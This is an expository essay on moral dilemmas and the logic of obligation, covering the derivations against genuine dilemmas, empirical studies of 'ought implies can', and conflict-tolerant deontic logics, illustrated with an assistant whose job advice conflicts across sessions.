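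Ranking moral rules so that the higher rule always wins would not get rid of all dilemmas. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that the rules have no fixed order. Preventing harm outweighs keeping a promise in Plato's case, but an important promise can outweigh a slight harm. A ranking would also not help Sophie in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells her to choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. She has the same reason to save each child, so there is no second rule to rank above or below the first.

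The fourth condition is the hardest to verify, because one requirement may be stronger even when someone can't tell which. Perhaps the student just can't predict what he would achieve in the war. If he knew he would make a real difference, he ought to go, and if he knew he would make none, he ought to stay. In a genuine dilemma, more information would not help, because neither requirement is stronger. An assistant that recommends A on Monday and B on Thursday because it can't tell which requirement is stronger has therefore not found a genuine dilemma.

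### Rules that people could obey in some other world

The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that dilemmas are real and do not make a moral code inconsistent. As noted earlier, OA and O¬A are not contradictories. She proposed that the rules producing such obligations are consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there.

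The encyclopedia applies the test to a defence lawyer, who must keep a client's disclosures confidential and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. These duties often conflict. But lawyers could fulfil both if clients never lied under oath, so the rules are consistent.

Marcus's test is little help to a lawyer who needs guidance because a client has just lied. A moral theory can fail to give this guidance by recommending incompatible actions or by recommending nothing, and the test rules out neither. The test is also very lenient. Taken literally, it passes "Keep every promise" together with "Break every promise", because people could obey both in a world where nobody made any promises.

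The advice about the job passes too, since in some possible world both jobs are part-time and in the same town. So a conflict in this world doesn't show that the principles behind the advice are inconsistent. Whether both pieces of advice can be true in this world depends on further premises about obligation.

### The first derivation

Two principles of standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, are enough to produce a contradiction. In the formulas below, → means "if … then", □ means "it is unavoidable that", and C means "the person can".

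- PC, the principle of deontic consistency: OA → ¬O¬A. Whatever is obligatory is not forbidden.
- PD: □(A → B) → (OA → OB). Whatever an obligatory act necessitates is obligatory too.

Let A be the student's staying with his mother and B his joining the Free French. The first three lines state the dilemma.

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | He ought to stay |
| 2 | OB | He ought to join |
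| 3 | ¬C(A & B) | He cannot do both |
| 4 | □(B → ¬A) | From 3: if he joins, he unavoidably does not stay |
| 5 | □(B → ¬A) → (OB → O¬A) | An instance of PD |
| 6 | O¬A | From 2, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | OA → ¬O¬A | PC |
| 8 | ¬O¬A | From 1 and 7 |

Lines 6 and 8 strictly contradict each other. Logicians usually use □ for logical necessity, but here it has to mean physical necessity. The student cannot both stay and join because he cannot be in two places at once, and no law of logic makes "stay" the opposite of "join".

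Without PD, we lose line 5 and therefore line 6. The student ought to stay and ought to join, but it does not follow that he ought to refrain from staying. Without PC, we lose lines 7 and 8. Staying is then both obligatory and forbidden, which is strange but not contradictory. Anyone who keeps both principles must deny that lines 1 to 3 are ever all true, and so must deny that there are genuine dilemmas.

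PC is hard to give up because it follows from two principles that most people find even harder to doubt: whatever is obligatory is permitted (OA → PA), and an act is permitted exactly when it is not forbidden (PA ↔ ¬O¬A). E. J. Lemmon believed in moral dilemmas but thought a logic of obligation without PC would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

PD is easier to attack, and rejecting it is a common response. One reason for rejecting it has nothing to do with dilemmas. Suppose you ought to help the victim of a robbery. You can do so only if there has been a robbery, so PD seems to imply that there ought to have been one. Logicians call this the Good Samaritan paradox, and they disagree about whether it refutes the principle or only a careless way of applying it. John Holbo responds differently, holding that principles like PC and PD are true only in ideal worlds. In our world, on his view,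 they serve as reminders to people in a conflict to look for a permissible option, though there may not be one.

### The second derivation

The second argument starts from the same three lines and adds two other principles. *Ought implies can* is the principle that people are obliged to do only what they can do. *Agglomeration* is the principle that if someone ought to do A and ought to do B, they ought to do both.

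| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | OA, OB, ¬C(A & B) | The dilemma, as before |
| 9 | (OA & OB) → O(A & B) | Agglomeration |
| 10 | O(A & B) | From 1, 2 and 9 |
| 11 | O(A & B) → C(A & B) | Ought implies can |
| 12 | ¬O(A & B) | From 3 and 11 |

Lines 10 and 12 contradict each other. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets out the three ways to avoid this, each of which has had defenders.

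| What to give up | Lines lost | What is then true of the student | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought implies can | 11 and 12 | He ought to do both, although he cannot | Lemmon, Trigg |
| Agglomeration | 9 and 10 | He ought to do each, but it is not the case that he ought to do both | Williams, van Fraassen |
| Genuine dilemmas | At least one of 1–3 | He does not have two all-things-considered obligations that he cannot jointly meet | Conee, Zimmerman, McConnell |

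For Lemmon and Roger Trigg, the student is a counterexample to "ought implies can". Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen kept that principle and took such cases to refute agglomeration. Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman consider the principles to be conceptual truths, so for them it is the dilemma that has to go. (There are also formal logics that do without one or another of these premises.)

Agglomeration is intuitive: if you ought to call your sister and ought to pay your rent, it seems to follow that you ought to do both. McConnell adds an analogy with necessity. If A is necessary and B is necessary, then "A and B" is necessary, and obligation looks like a kind of moral necessity. The analogy is suggestive at best, because whatever is necessary is also true, whereas people often fail to do what is obligatory.

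Most of the debate has concerned the second argument, perhaps because of Williams's influential 1965 essay. According to the encyclopedia, this is odd, since the principles in the first argument are better candidates for conceptual truths. David Brink is one of the few to have recognised the first argument's importance. That argument makes Williams's solution incomplete. Giving up agglomeration blocks line 10, but lines 6 and 8 still follow, so a defender of dilemmas has to reject a premise in each argument.

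The arguments are also connected, because agglomeration and "ought implies can" together entail PC. If you ought to do A and ought to refrain from A, then by agglomeration you ought to do both at once. That is impossible, so "ought implies can" rules it out. A philosopher who keeps those two principles therefore can't avoid the first argument by rejecting PC.

If the only reason to reject agglomeration is that it conflicts with dilemmas, an opponent can reply just as fairly that the only reason to believe in dilemmas is a set of examples that conflict with agglomeration. To avoid this standoff, defenders of dilemmas need independent reasons to doubt the premises they reject. According to the encyclopedia, they have most often found such reasons for doubting PD and "ought implies can", and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has done the most to supply them.

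### Outweighed obligations and a choice of either

Those who deny that dilemmas exist still have to explain why there seem to be so many. McConnell discusses Isabella in *Measure for Measure*, a nun who can save her brother's life only by sleeping with the man who has condemned him. A defender of dilemmas will ask what she ought to do, if this is not a dilemma. McConnell replies that someone who denies dilemmas need not know the answer. Historians with evidence for two conflicting hypotheses may be unable to choose between them, but nobody concludes that both are true.

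Ross provides the usual framework for this reply. A *prima facie obligation* is one that holds unless a stronger obligation outweighs it. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and you come across an accident on the way, you have a prima facie obligation to go to lunch and another to help the victim. Both obligations are real, but only one of them, helping the victim, is what you ought to do all things considered.

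With this distinction, "ought to do A" and "ought to do B" can both be true without a dilemma, provided at least one "ought" is only prima facie. Neither derivation then applies, because both are about all-things-considered obligations. But the distinction doesn't prove that one obligation is always stronger. Ross thought that circumstances could override any moral rule. Lisa Tessman argues instead that some requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that no benefit can make up for violating them. If two such requirements conflict, anyone who faces both will fail morally whatever they do.

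Sophie's case needs a different answer because both obligations come from the same rule, so one cannot outweigh the other. Zimmerman and others say that her obligation is disjunctive, meaning that she ought to save one child or the other. In symbols, O(A ∨ B) replaces OA and OB, where ∨ means "or". She can fulfil this obligation, so no contradiction follows. We already think this way in milder cases. A donor who can afford to support only one of several good charities does no wrong by choosing one, and neither does a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people.

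But the swimmer only fails to save someone, whereas Sophie has to choose a child for the guard to kill. Some philosophers think the disjunctive answer works when two acts are each obligatory but is much less convincing when every available act is forbidden. Peter Vallentyne has argued that plausible principles of deontic logic may rule out dilemmas of obligation but allow dilemmas of prohibition.

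If the disjunctive answer is right, an adviser who told Sophie "You ought to save your son" and later "You ought to save your daughter" would have made two errors, because neither choice was obligatory.

### Guilt, remorse and regret

Another argument that genuine dilemmas exist starts from how people feel after choosing. If the student joins the Free French, he will feel guilty about leaving his mother, and if he stays, he will feel guilty about not fighting. Philosophers call such lingering feelings *moral residue*. Williams and Marcus argued, roughly, that guilt would be appropriate whichever choice he made, and that guilt is appropriate only if one has done something wrong. They concluded that he would do wrong either way, which makes his situation a genuine dilemma.

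McConnell replies that this argument is circular, because saying that the student should feel guilt or remorse, and not just very strong regret, already assumes that he acted wrongly. Some painful feeling is appropriate, but it may be regret, which doesn't involve believing that one has done wrong. The encyclopedia gives Edmund Santurri's example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she is right to think that she did nothing wrong.

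A second reply is that guilt may be understandable, and in a way fitting, even without wrongdoing. A man is driving carefully down a village street when a boy on a sled slides under his car and dies. The driver could not have seen the boy and was not at fault. Yet if he calmly said he had nothing to feel guilty about, we would think something was wrong with him.

Moral residue also doesn't show which of the two ways of keeping dilemmas is right. Lemmon's side could explain the student's guilt by saying that he ought to have done both, and Williams's side could explain the same guilt by saying that he ought to have done the one he didn't do. Residue proves even less in ordinary advice. A user who would miss the old colleagues after leaving a job, or the higher salary after staying, has reason for some regret either way, but this doesn't show that both recommendations were true.

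### Whether ought implies can

Line 11 uses the principle that "ought implies can", and there are reasons to accept or reject it that are unrelated to dilemmas. One reason to accept it is that obligations are supposed to guide what people do, and an obligation can't guide someone who is unable to meet it. The main difficulty is that people sometimes make themselves unable to meet their obligations.

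Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, describe Adams, who has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. Adams decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45, when it is too late to arrive on time. If ought implies can, it is no longer true at 11:45 that he ought to meet Brown at noon, so he seems to have escaped an obligation by staying at home.

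A defender can reply by attaching times to the principle, as Cohen (2018) does in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*: if a person ought to do something at time t, then the person can do it at t. At 11:30 Adams could still keep his promise, and he ought to have left. We can blame him for staying at home then without supposing that he is still obligated once he can no longer keep the promise.

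Knowingly making two incompatible promises raises the same problem. McConnell sets such cases aside, arguing that a conflict people create by their own wrongdoing does not make morality incoherent. Alan Donagan accepted that they are dilemmas of a kind but thought they revealed no deep flaw in moral theory. Thomas Hill takes the stricter view that morality requires people to decide rightly from the present moment on, however badly they behaved before.

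### Asking people

Many philosophers hold that "ought implies can" is true because of what the words mean. Henne and colleagues point out that this can be tested. If "ought" entails "can" the way "bachelor" entails "male", competent speakers who know that Adams can't arrive by noon should deny that he ought to, just as those who know that Pat is not male should deny that Pat is a bachelor.

*Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight experiments with American participants recruited online, about 40 in each condition. In one story, Walter promises to pick up Brown at the airport but has a serious car accident and is physically unable to go. Participants chose among four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Eighty percent chose "obligated but not able".

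Their fourth experiment is close to the second derivation. Jessica, a lifeguard, sees two swimmers who are about to drown. They are too far apart for her to rescue both, and she rescues one. Of the 41 participants, 93% said that she had a duty to rescue both and was not physically able to. If we take this at face value, they accepted lines 3 and 10 together and rejected "ought implies can", as Lemmon and Trigg did. But they did not blame Jessica, and their average agreement that she deserved blame was 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 7.

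The results hardly changed when the inability was lifelong, or when no human could have swum fast enough to save a drowning girl. In the last experiment, 85% again said Walter was obligated but unable, while 97% of those asked about blame said he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri concluded that common sense rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, found a different pattern. Their participants read about Adams's lunch in two versions, one where he stays at home on purpose and one where his car breaks down on the way. They then rated, from −50 to 50, their agreement that at 11:45 he still ought to meet Brown at noon. 60% agreed when he had stayed at home, and 68% disagreed when his car had broken down. In a second experiment, judgments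 about what someone ought to do correlated with judgments of blame but not of ability. A third experiment found the same effect of blame for moral obligations, but not for what people ought to do to fulfil their own desires.

These two sets of results do not fit together well. Walter was not to blame for his accident, nor Adams for his breakdown, yet most participants said that Walter was obligated and most denied that Adams ought to keep his appointment. The results probably differ because Chituc and colleagues specified the time, while Buckwalter and Turri left it open whether Walter was still obligated after the accident.

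Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, tested this explanation. With the original wording of the Walter story, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". When the options read "obligated, even if he is not able" and "not obligated, because he is not able", only 5% chose the first and 88% chose the second. Merely putting the inability before the obligation lowered the original 88% to 47.5%. In a follow-up, 23 of 31 people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" said they did not mean that Walter was still obligated after the accident. They had apparently been summarising the story in order, with the obligation first and then the accident.

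Kurthy and colleagues tested whether the word "because" had led participants to their answer, using a story about a paralysed playground worker who cannot remove broken glass. 88% said that he was not obligated with the connectives and 84% without them, so the wording had little effect there. (Both versions asked whether he was "still" obligated "under these circumstances", which made the time clear.) In their version of the lifeguard story, 79% denied that Jessica was obligated to rescue both swimmers. Most of the nine people who disagreed explained that she should at least try, which she can do.

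For blameless inability, the evidence now favours the view that people accept the principle once they understand the question. Cohen likewise argues that the survey results are compatible with the principle being both intuitive and true. The responses to Adams's deliberate delay are harder to explain as misunderstanding. Participants read both versions of his story, so they could compare them, and Henne and colleagues report that the order made no difference. Kurthy and colleagues think that some participants may have misread a rather bizarre story, and suggest that self-inflicted inability may be an exception to a principle that people otherwise accept. But an entailment that holds by virtue of meaning has no exceptions, and we would expect far fewer than 60% of participants to contradict one, just as we would expect few people to call an unmarried woman a bachelor.

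None of this would show that the principle is false. Someone can defend it as a moral claim about what it is fair to require of people, and a survey about word meaning doesn't bear on that claim. The second derivation needs only that the principle is true. But if the principle is a moral claim, lines 10 and 12 follow from a moral premise that an opponent can reject without misusing any words.

In *How "Ought" Exceeds but Implies "Can"*, Turri proposes, as a compromise, that when we tell people they ought to do something, we may be describing a responsibility, encouraging them to act, or both. In a scenario given to 120 participants, Alex had promised to deliver a package by 4pm, and his sister Julia told him that he ought to. Participants rated on a 7-point scale whether she was describing a moral obligation and whether she was encouraging him to go.

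| What Julia adds | Describing an obligation | Encouraging him |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about whether he can | 4.82 | 6.38 |
| He can just make it | 4.88 | 5.83 |
| He can no longer make it | 5.08 | 4.33 |

Inability did not significantly change the first rating. It lowered the second considerably, though its average stayed slightly above the midpoint. Turri concludes that people can have responsibilities they are unable to fulfill, but that it is normally pointless to encourage them to do what they can't.

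An assistant's advice is mostly encouragement. On Turri's view, an assistant that told the user both to take the new job and to stay in the old one would be giving useless advice, but not necessarily making a false statement about the user's responsibilities. Encouragement is too weak for line 12, which has to be a claim that the user has no such obligation.

### The two jobs

We can apply both derivations to the advice about the job. Let A be taking the new job and B be staying in the old one. The user cannot do both, and both replies are about what the user should do, all things considered.

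Both derivations show that the two replies cannot both be true. In the first, staying in the old job requires not taking the new one, so if the user should stay, the user should refrain from taking the new job. But if the user should take it, then by PC it is not the case that the user should refrain. In the second, if both replies were true, the user should take the new job and stay in the old one, but doing both is impossible.

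The first derivation is more convincing here. It needs only one instance of PD, the step from "You should stay where you are" to "You should not take the new job". The Good Samaritan paradox gives us little reason to doubt this step, because the step concerns two options in a single choice, not a good deed and the misfortune that made it necessary. An assistant that wrote "You should stay where you are, but I'm not saying you should turn the other job down" would baffle most users.

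Even so, the result is only that the replies are contraries, since neither derivation shows that one of them is true.

Believers in dilemmas could reject the result, but they would have little motive to do so here. They think only some conflicts are dilemmas, and a better salary or a shorter commute is a reason to prefer a job without being a requirement to take it. This fits the finding by Chituc and colleagues that participants treated an "ought" about fulfilling one's own desires differently from a moral one, since most career advice is about what the user wants.

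The case changes if the user has promised the new firm to start on Monday and the present employer to stay until the end of the year. "You should keep your word to the new firm" and "You should keep your word to your employer" can then both be true as statements of prima facie obligations. An assistant that gave one reply in each session may have said nothing false, but each reply would have left out the other promise. On Hill's view, the assistant owes the user the same kind of answer whether or not the user caused the problem, because there is still something the user ought to do now, even if it is only to break one of the promises and make amends.

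The derivations also assume that a single person has both obligations. When an assistant advises both the buyer and the seller of a house, agglomeration does not apply, because neither person has both obligations. Some opponents of moral dilemmas therefore accept conflicts between different people's obligations. They take the logic of obligation to be about someone who can choose, and neither the buyer nor the seller can choose what both of them will do.

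## Logics of obligation, with and without room for conflict

The user in the earlier example has promised the new firm to start on Monday and the present employer to stay until the end of the year. In one session the assistant writes "You should start at the new firm on Monday", and in another it writes "You should stay until the end of the year." A checker that compares many outputs has to work out what follows from them, because two outputs can look unrelated and still have incompatible consequences. Those consequences depend on the logic of obligation that the checker uses. In the most familiar one, the two recommendations contradict each other. If we weaken that logic only enough to make them consistent, they imply that the user ought to do everything.

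### The standard system

Ernst Mally worked out a logic of "ought" in the 1920s and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, was the first to build one explicitly on propositional logic. Georg Henrik von Wright revived the subject in the early 1950s, and what logicians call standard deontic logic emerged in the following decade. (A survey chapter with the same title, *Deontic Logic*, describes the name as a misnomer, since the system is no longer a standard.) It adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic:

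- K: O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
- D: OA → ¬O¬A. This is the principle of deontic consistency from the derivations about the student and his mother.
- Necessitation: if A is a theorem of the logic, so is OA.

K and necessitation together yield two more principles we have already met, *closure* and *agglomeration*. Closure is the principle that if A logically implies B, then OA implies OB. When A logically implies B, A → B is a theorem, so O(A → B) is a theorem by necessitation, and K then gives OA → OB. Agglomeration is the principle that (OA & OB) → O(A & B). It follows because A → (B → (A & B)) is a theorem, so we can apply necessitation once and then K twice.

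The usual semantics uses possible worlds. Some of them are ideal, meaning that everything in them is as it ought to be, and

OA is true ⟺ A holds in every ideal world.

Van Fraassen, in *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*, described this idea as one of the assumptions from which logicians had built their minimal system. It resembles Kratzer's account of "must", with ideal worlds in place of the top-ranked ones. For A to be permitted (PA), A must hold in at least one ideal world. Axiom D amounts to assuming that at least one ideal world exists.

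OA and O¬A are never both true, because if they were, every ideal world would contain both A and ¬A. No world contains both, so there would be no ideal worlds, contrary to D. For the same reason, the two promises cannot both create obligations if we consider only worlds that are possible in the user's circumstances. Let N be starting at the new firm on Monday and E staying with the employer until the end of the year. No possible world contains both, so no ideal world does, and at least one of ON and OE is false. A checker that uses this logic will report a contradiction whenever two recommendations cannot both be carried out. The axioms exclude moral dilemmas from the start, so we learn nothing about them from its report.

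### From one conflict to everything

The obvious way to allow dilemmas is to delete D and keep the rest. Lemmon's rejection of "ought implies can" has this effect because, given agglomeration and closure, that principle holds if and only if D does. But deleting only D causes trouble once we draw consequences from the two promises. Let H be any act, such as selling the house.

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
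|---|---|---|
| 1 | ON | The promise to the new firm |
| 2 | OE | The promise to the employer |
| 3 | O(N & E) | Agglomeration |
| 4 | □((N & E) → H) | N & E is impossible, so in no possible world is it true while H is false |
| 5 | OH | From 3 and 4 by closure |

Line 5 uses the broader form of closure that the earlier derivations needed, where A may imply B because of the facts as well as because of logic. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call the corresponding principle for OA and O¬A *deontic explosion*, and call a logic conflict-tolerant only if it avoids this explosion. The semantics gives the same result more quickly. Without D there may be no ideal worlds, and then every act trivially occurs in all of them.

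This is a serious problem for a checker that derives consequences before it compares outputs. H could also be *not* selling the house, so the assistant now seems to have recommended both selling and not selling it. It also seems to have recommended letting the tomatoes die, which conflicts with a sensible reply about watering them. One conflict over a job makes every other recommendation in the log look inconsistent, and the result doesn't identify the job conflict as the source.

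A natural repair is to combine two obligations only when the user can fulfil both. This blocks line 3, but Lou Goble, in a chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2013), shows that it hardly helps:

1. From ON, closure gives O(N ∨ H): the user ought to start at the new firm or sell the house.
2. From OE, closure gives O¬N, because staying rules out starting on Monday. Closure then gives O(¬N ∨ H).
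3. The user can fulfil both of these obligations by selling the house, so we may combine them into O((N ∨ H) & (¬N ∨ H)).
4. The formula inside the brackets is equivalent to H, so OH follows.

Impossible acts are now safe, but everything the user *could* do is still obligatory.

### Post the letter or burn it

The repair failed because closure allowed us to add "or sell the house" to an unrelated obligation. Alf Ross pointed out this kind of step in 1941. If you ought to post a letter, then by closure you ought to post it or burn it, since posting it makes "you post it or burn it" true. Yet someone who hears "You ought to post it or burn it" will think that burning it is acceptable.

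Defenders of closure reply that the conclusion is true but misleading. It states a weaker requirement than the original, and burning the letter would meet the weaker requirement while violating the original. People don't normally state the weaker requirement when they know the stronger one, so hearers assume they are being offered a choice. This is a reasonable defence of the logic, but a program that stores derived recommendations without their premises could still make mistakes. If it has stored "post it or burn it" and then receives a report that the user burned the letter, it may mark the advice as followed.

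Doubts about closure are much older than Ross. Stephen Langton, who died in 1228, pointed out that a man who wills to visit his sick father does not will that his father be sick, although he cannot visit a sick father unless his father is sick. Replacing "wills" with "ought" gives a problem similar to the Good Samaritan paradox.

Van der Torre and Tan keep closure but restrict when it can be used. Their two-phase logic first combines all the obligations that can be fulfilled together, and only then draws weaker conclusions from the combinations. This blocks the derivation that led to selling the house, which weakened the obligations in steps 1 and 2 before combining them in step 3. To enforce the order, the logic has one "ought" for premises and another for conclusions. Goble objects that ordinary language shows no sign of two such meanings, and that whether a conclusion follows should not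 depend on the order in which someone derived it. The objection counts against two-phase logic as an account of what "ought" means, but it counts less against using the logic in a checker, since a programmer can choose an order simply because it prevents false alarms.

### Van Fraassen and the missing inference

In 1973 van Fraassen proposed building a logic of obligation on directives, such as commands or promises. In the simpler version, OA is true if the user can fulfil some single directive and doing so guarantees A. The two promises are the directives N and E, so ON and OE are both true. Fulfilling just one of them does not guarantee N & E, so agglomeration fails. Without agglomeration, selling the house does not become obligatory.

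This simple version loses some inferences that seem valid. Suppose that by law Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and that according to his religion he ought not to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to perform alternative service, but no single directive guarantees that. Van Fraassen, who credited this problem to Robert Stalnaker, allows for it in a more complicated version, where OA is true if some *set* of directives that can all be fulfilled together guarantees A. Smith can obey both the law and his religion, but only by performing alternative service. The two promises still cannot be combined, because no one can keep both.

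Goble points out that even this version does not make the argument about Smith valid. Suppose that Smith's only directives are "Fight" and "Don't fight". The first makes it true that Smith ought to fight, and therefore (by Ross's step) that he ought to fight or perform alternative service. The second makes it true that he ought not to fight. Both premises of the argument are true, but neither directive supports the conclusion that he ought to perform alternative service. Whether the conclusion holds depends on which directives Smith was given, and we can't work those out from a list of true "ought" sentences. A checker built on this logic would therefore need to keep the assistant's original recommendations separate from anything it had derived from them.

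### Horty's defaults

John Horty recast van Fraassen's second version in default logic, a logic of rules that apply unless something blocks them. "The user has promised to start on Monday, so the user should start on Monday" is such a rule, and so is its counterpart for the employer. We accept as many rules as we can without committing ourselves to something impossible, and the result is called an *extension*. The two promises have two extensions, one containing N and one containing E, because we can start with either rule and must then reject the other.

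There are two ways to derive obligations from the extensions. On the bold reading, an act is obligatory if it follows from at least one extension. ON and OE are then both true but O(N & E) is not, which is van Fraassen's result. On the cautious reading, an act is obligatory only if it follows from every extension. ON and OE are then both false, but O(N ∨ E) is true. The user ought to keep one promise or the other, so quitting to go travelling would be wrong. Zimmerman and others gave this answer about Sophie. The cautious reading preserves all the principles of the standard system because it removes the conflict. It also allows a new premise to cancel an old conclusion. Someone who knew only about the promise to the new firm would infer ON, and would have to withdraw it on hearing about the other promise.

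Priorities can settle a conflict that the cautious reading leaves open. If the promise to the employer is more important, we accept E first and then reject N, so OE is true and ON is not. Goble describes a procedure that takes obligations in order of weight and accepts each one that is compatible with those already accepted. Suppose the new firm is in another city, and the user has also agreed, less solemnly, to collect a neighbour's child from the local school on Monday. The procedure accepts staying at the present job, rejects starting at the firm, and then accepts collecting the child, which conflicts only with starting at the firm. A simpler rule that discards every obligation in conflict with a weightier one would also discard collecting the child, even though the user is not going to the other city. Where two obligations are not ranked against each other, we run the procedure once for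 each possible order and keep only the conclusions that follow every time.

The same procedure handles conflicts among three or more outputs when no two of them conflict. "Don't take the job in Leeds", "Don't take the job in York" and "Take one of the two" are compatible in pairs, but nobody can follow all three. A checker that compares outputs only in pairs will miss this conflict.

Logic does not supply the weights, so they must come from elsewhere. *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts* (2020) proposes a system in which a conflict between norms remains unsolved unless the norms come from sources that can be compared. A legal system can often rank its sources, for example by putting a constitution above a local bylaw. But an assistant that has advised keeping each of two promises may not have indicated which matters more.

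### Goble's restricted closure

All these logics restrict how we combine obligations. In *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009), Goble instead restricted closure. In his logics, if A implies B, we may go from OA to OB only when there is no conflicting obligation O¬A.

We can then keep agglomeration, even for the two promises. O(N & E) follows, although nobody can do both. But because N & E is impossible, its negation is unavoidable, and necessitation makes whatever is unavoidable obligatory. N & E is therefore conflicted, closure does not apply to it, and we cannot go on to derive that the user should sell the house. (Other versions keep "ought implies can" and combine only compatible obligations.)

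Goble's restricted closure also gives the right result in Smith's case if we add that his obligation not to fight is unconflicted, which anyone telling the story would probably assume. But suppose Roberts ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service, and also ought not to pay federal taxes but to volunteer to help the homeless. The conflict is only about taxes, so we would expect to conclude that he ought to register and ought to volunteer. Restricted closure cannot give us both conclusions, because at least one of the two compound obligations must be conflicted, and the rule derives nothing from a conflicted obligation. Assistants often put several recommendations in one sentence, so a checker using this logic could lose sound advice about savings because it was in the same sentence as disputed advice about a job.

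Goble later reported being less optimistic about these logics, and proposed another that handles both Smith and Roberts. It permits the step from "A and B" to "A" but not Ross's step from "A" to "A or B". To block Ross's step, the logic allows only a short list of exchanges between equivalent formulas, such as replacing "A and B" with "B and A". If all equivalent formulas could be exchanged, we could replace "A" with "A and (A or B)", then drop the first half to get "A or B". Goble had no semantics for the logic, and thought it would seem ad hoc without a better account of which exchanges to allow.

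How far a logic combines obligations can also depend on the premises. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte designed an adaptive logic, based on one of Goble's, that combines conflicting obligations "as much as possible" and gives the same results as the standard system when there is no conflict. This suits a log in which most recommendations are compatible.

### Living with contradictions

*Paraconsistent* logics keep both closure and agglomeration but reject the classical rule that a contradiction implies every sentence. In one of them, defended by Graham Priest, a sentence can be both true and false, so N and ¬N can both hold in an ideal world without H also holding. From the two promises we can still derive O¬N by closure and O(N & ¬N) by agglomeration, but not an obligation to sell the house.

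Allowing a statement to be both true and false invalidates disjunctive syllogism, the familiar inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B. If A is both true and false, "A or B" and "not A" are both true even when B is simply false. The argument about Smith depends on this inference, so it fails too. A defender can add the premise that "Smith fights" is not both true and false. But Goble observes that a language able to express this can also define a stronger "not" that means "not true at all". If someone ought to do A and also ought not to do A, with "not" in this stronger sense, everything becomes obligatory again.

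*A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas* (2005) takes the most radical position. It keeps the principles that lead from a dilemma to a contradiction and accepts the contradiction as both true and false. If that is right, even proving that two pieces of moral advice contradict each other would not show that either was mistaken, and there would be little reason to compare outputs. But belief in true contradictions is a minority view even among paraconsistent logicians, and the alternatives already discussed avoid explosion without it.

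The approaches differ as follows on the two promises. None of them yields OH.

| Approach | Single obligations | O(N & E) | O(N ∨ E) | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Fraassen, single directives | ON and OE | No | Yes | Combining obligations, even compatible ones |
| Horty, bold | ON and OE | No | Yes | Combining obligations from different extensions |
| Horty, cautious | Neither | No | Yes | Both conflicting obligations |
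| Horty, employer ranked first | OE | No | Yes | The lower-ranked obligation |
| Goble, restricted closure | ON and OE | Yes | Not guaranteed | Closure for conflicted obligations |
| Paraconsistent | ON and OE | Yes | Yes | Disjunctive syllogism |

### "Don't drive tonight; if you drive, drive slowly"

The standard system also produces contradictions from advice that contains no real conflict, unlike the promises above, which the user cannot both keep. Suppose a user has slept badly for a week, and the assistant replies, "Don't drive tonight. If you drive, drive slowly." This is sensible fallback advice. Let d mean that the user drives and s that the user drives slowly. The obvious translation of the advice is O¬d and d → Os. If the user drives anyway, d is true, so Os follows. Driving slowly is a way of driving, so closure gives Od, which D does not allow alongside O¬d.

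Roderick Chisholm found a similar paradox in 1963 that does not depend on one act being a way of doing another, so closure is harder to blame for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a version about a promise, where k stands for keeping the promise and a for apologising.

| Line | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ok | You should keep your promise |
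| 2 | O(k → ¬a) | It ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise |
| 3 | ¬k → Oa | If you do not keep it, you should apologise |
| 4 | ¬k | You do not keep it |
| 5 | O¬a | From 1 and 2 by axiom K |
| 6 | Oa | From 3 and 4 |

Lines 5 and 6 are incompatible by D, although the first four sentences seem consistent. Moving the "ought" in line 2 or line 3 avoids the contradiction, but the rewritten line then follows from another line. If we write line 3 as O(¬k → a), it follows from line 1 alone, because you keep your promise in every ideal world, and any claim about ideal worlds where you break it is trivially true. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if you break your promise, you burn down the office. If we instead write line 2 as k → O¬a, it follows from line 4 alone, because in propositional logic a conditional with a false first part is true. Neither translation works, since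 each of the four sentences seems to add something that the others do not.

The standard system fails here because it divides worlds only into ideal ones and the rest, and fallback advice is about which of the rest are better. Van Fraassen and others therefore introduced *conditional obligation*, written O(B | A) and read "given A, it ought to be that B". In a common version of the semantics, we rank all the worlds and say that

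O(B | A) is true ⟺ B holds in all the best worlds where A holds.

For the tired user, the best worlds have no driving, the next best have slow driving, and the worst have fast driving. "Don't drive" is true because the user doesn't drive in the best worlds overall. "If you drive, drive slowly" is true because the user drives slowly in the best of the worlds with driving. "If you drive, drive fast" is correctly false. No contradiction follows. The promise works the same way, since keeping it without apologising is best, breaking it and apologising is next, and breaking it without apologising is worst.

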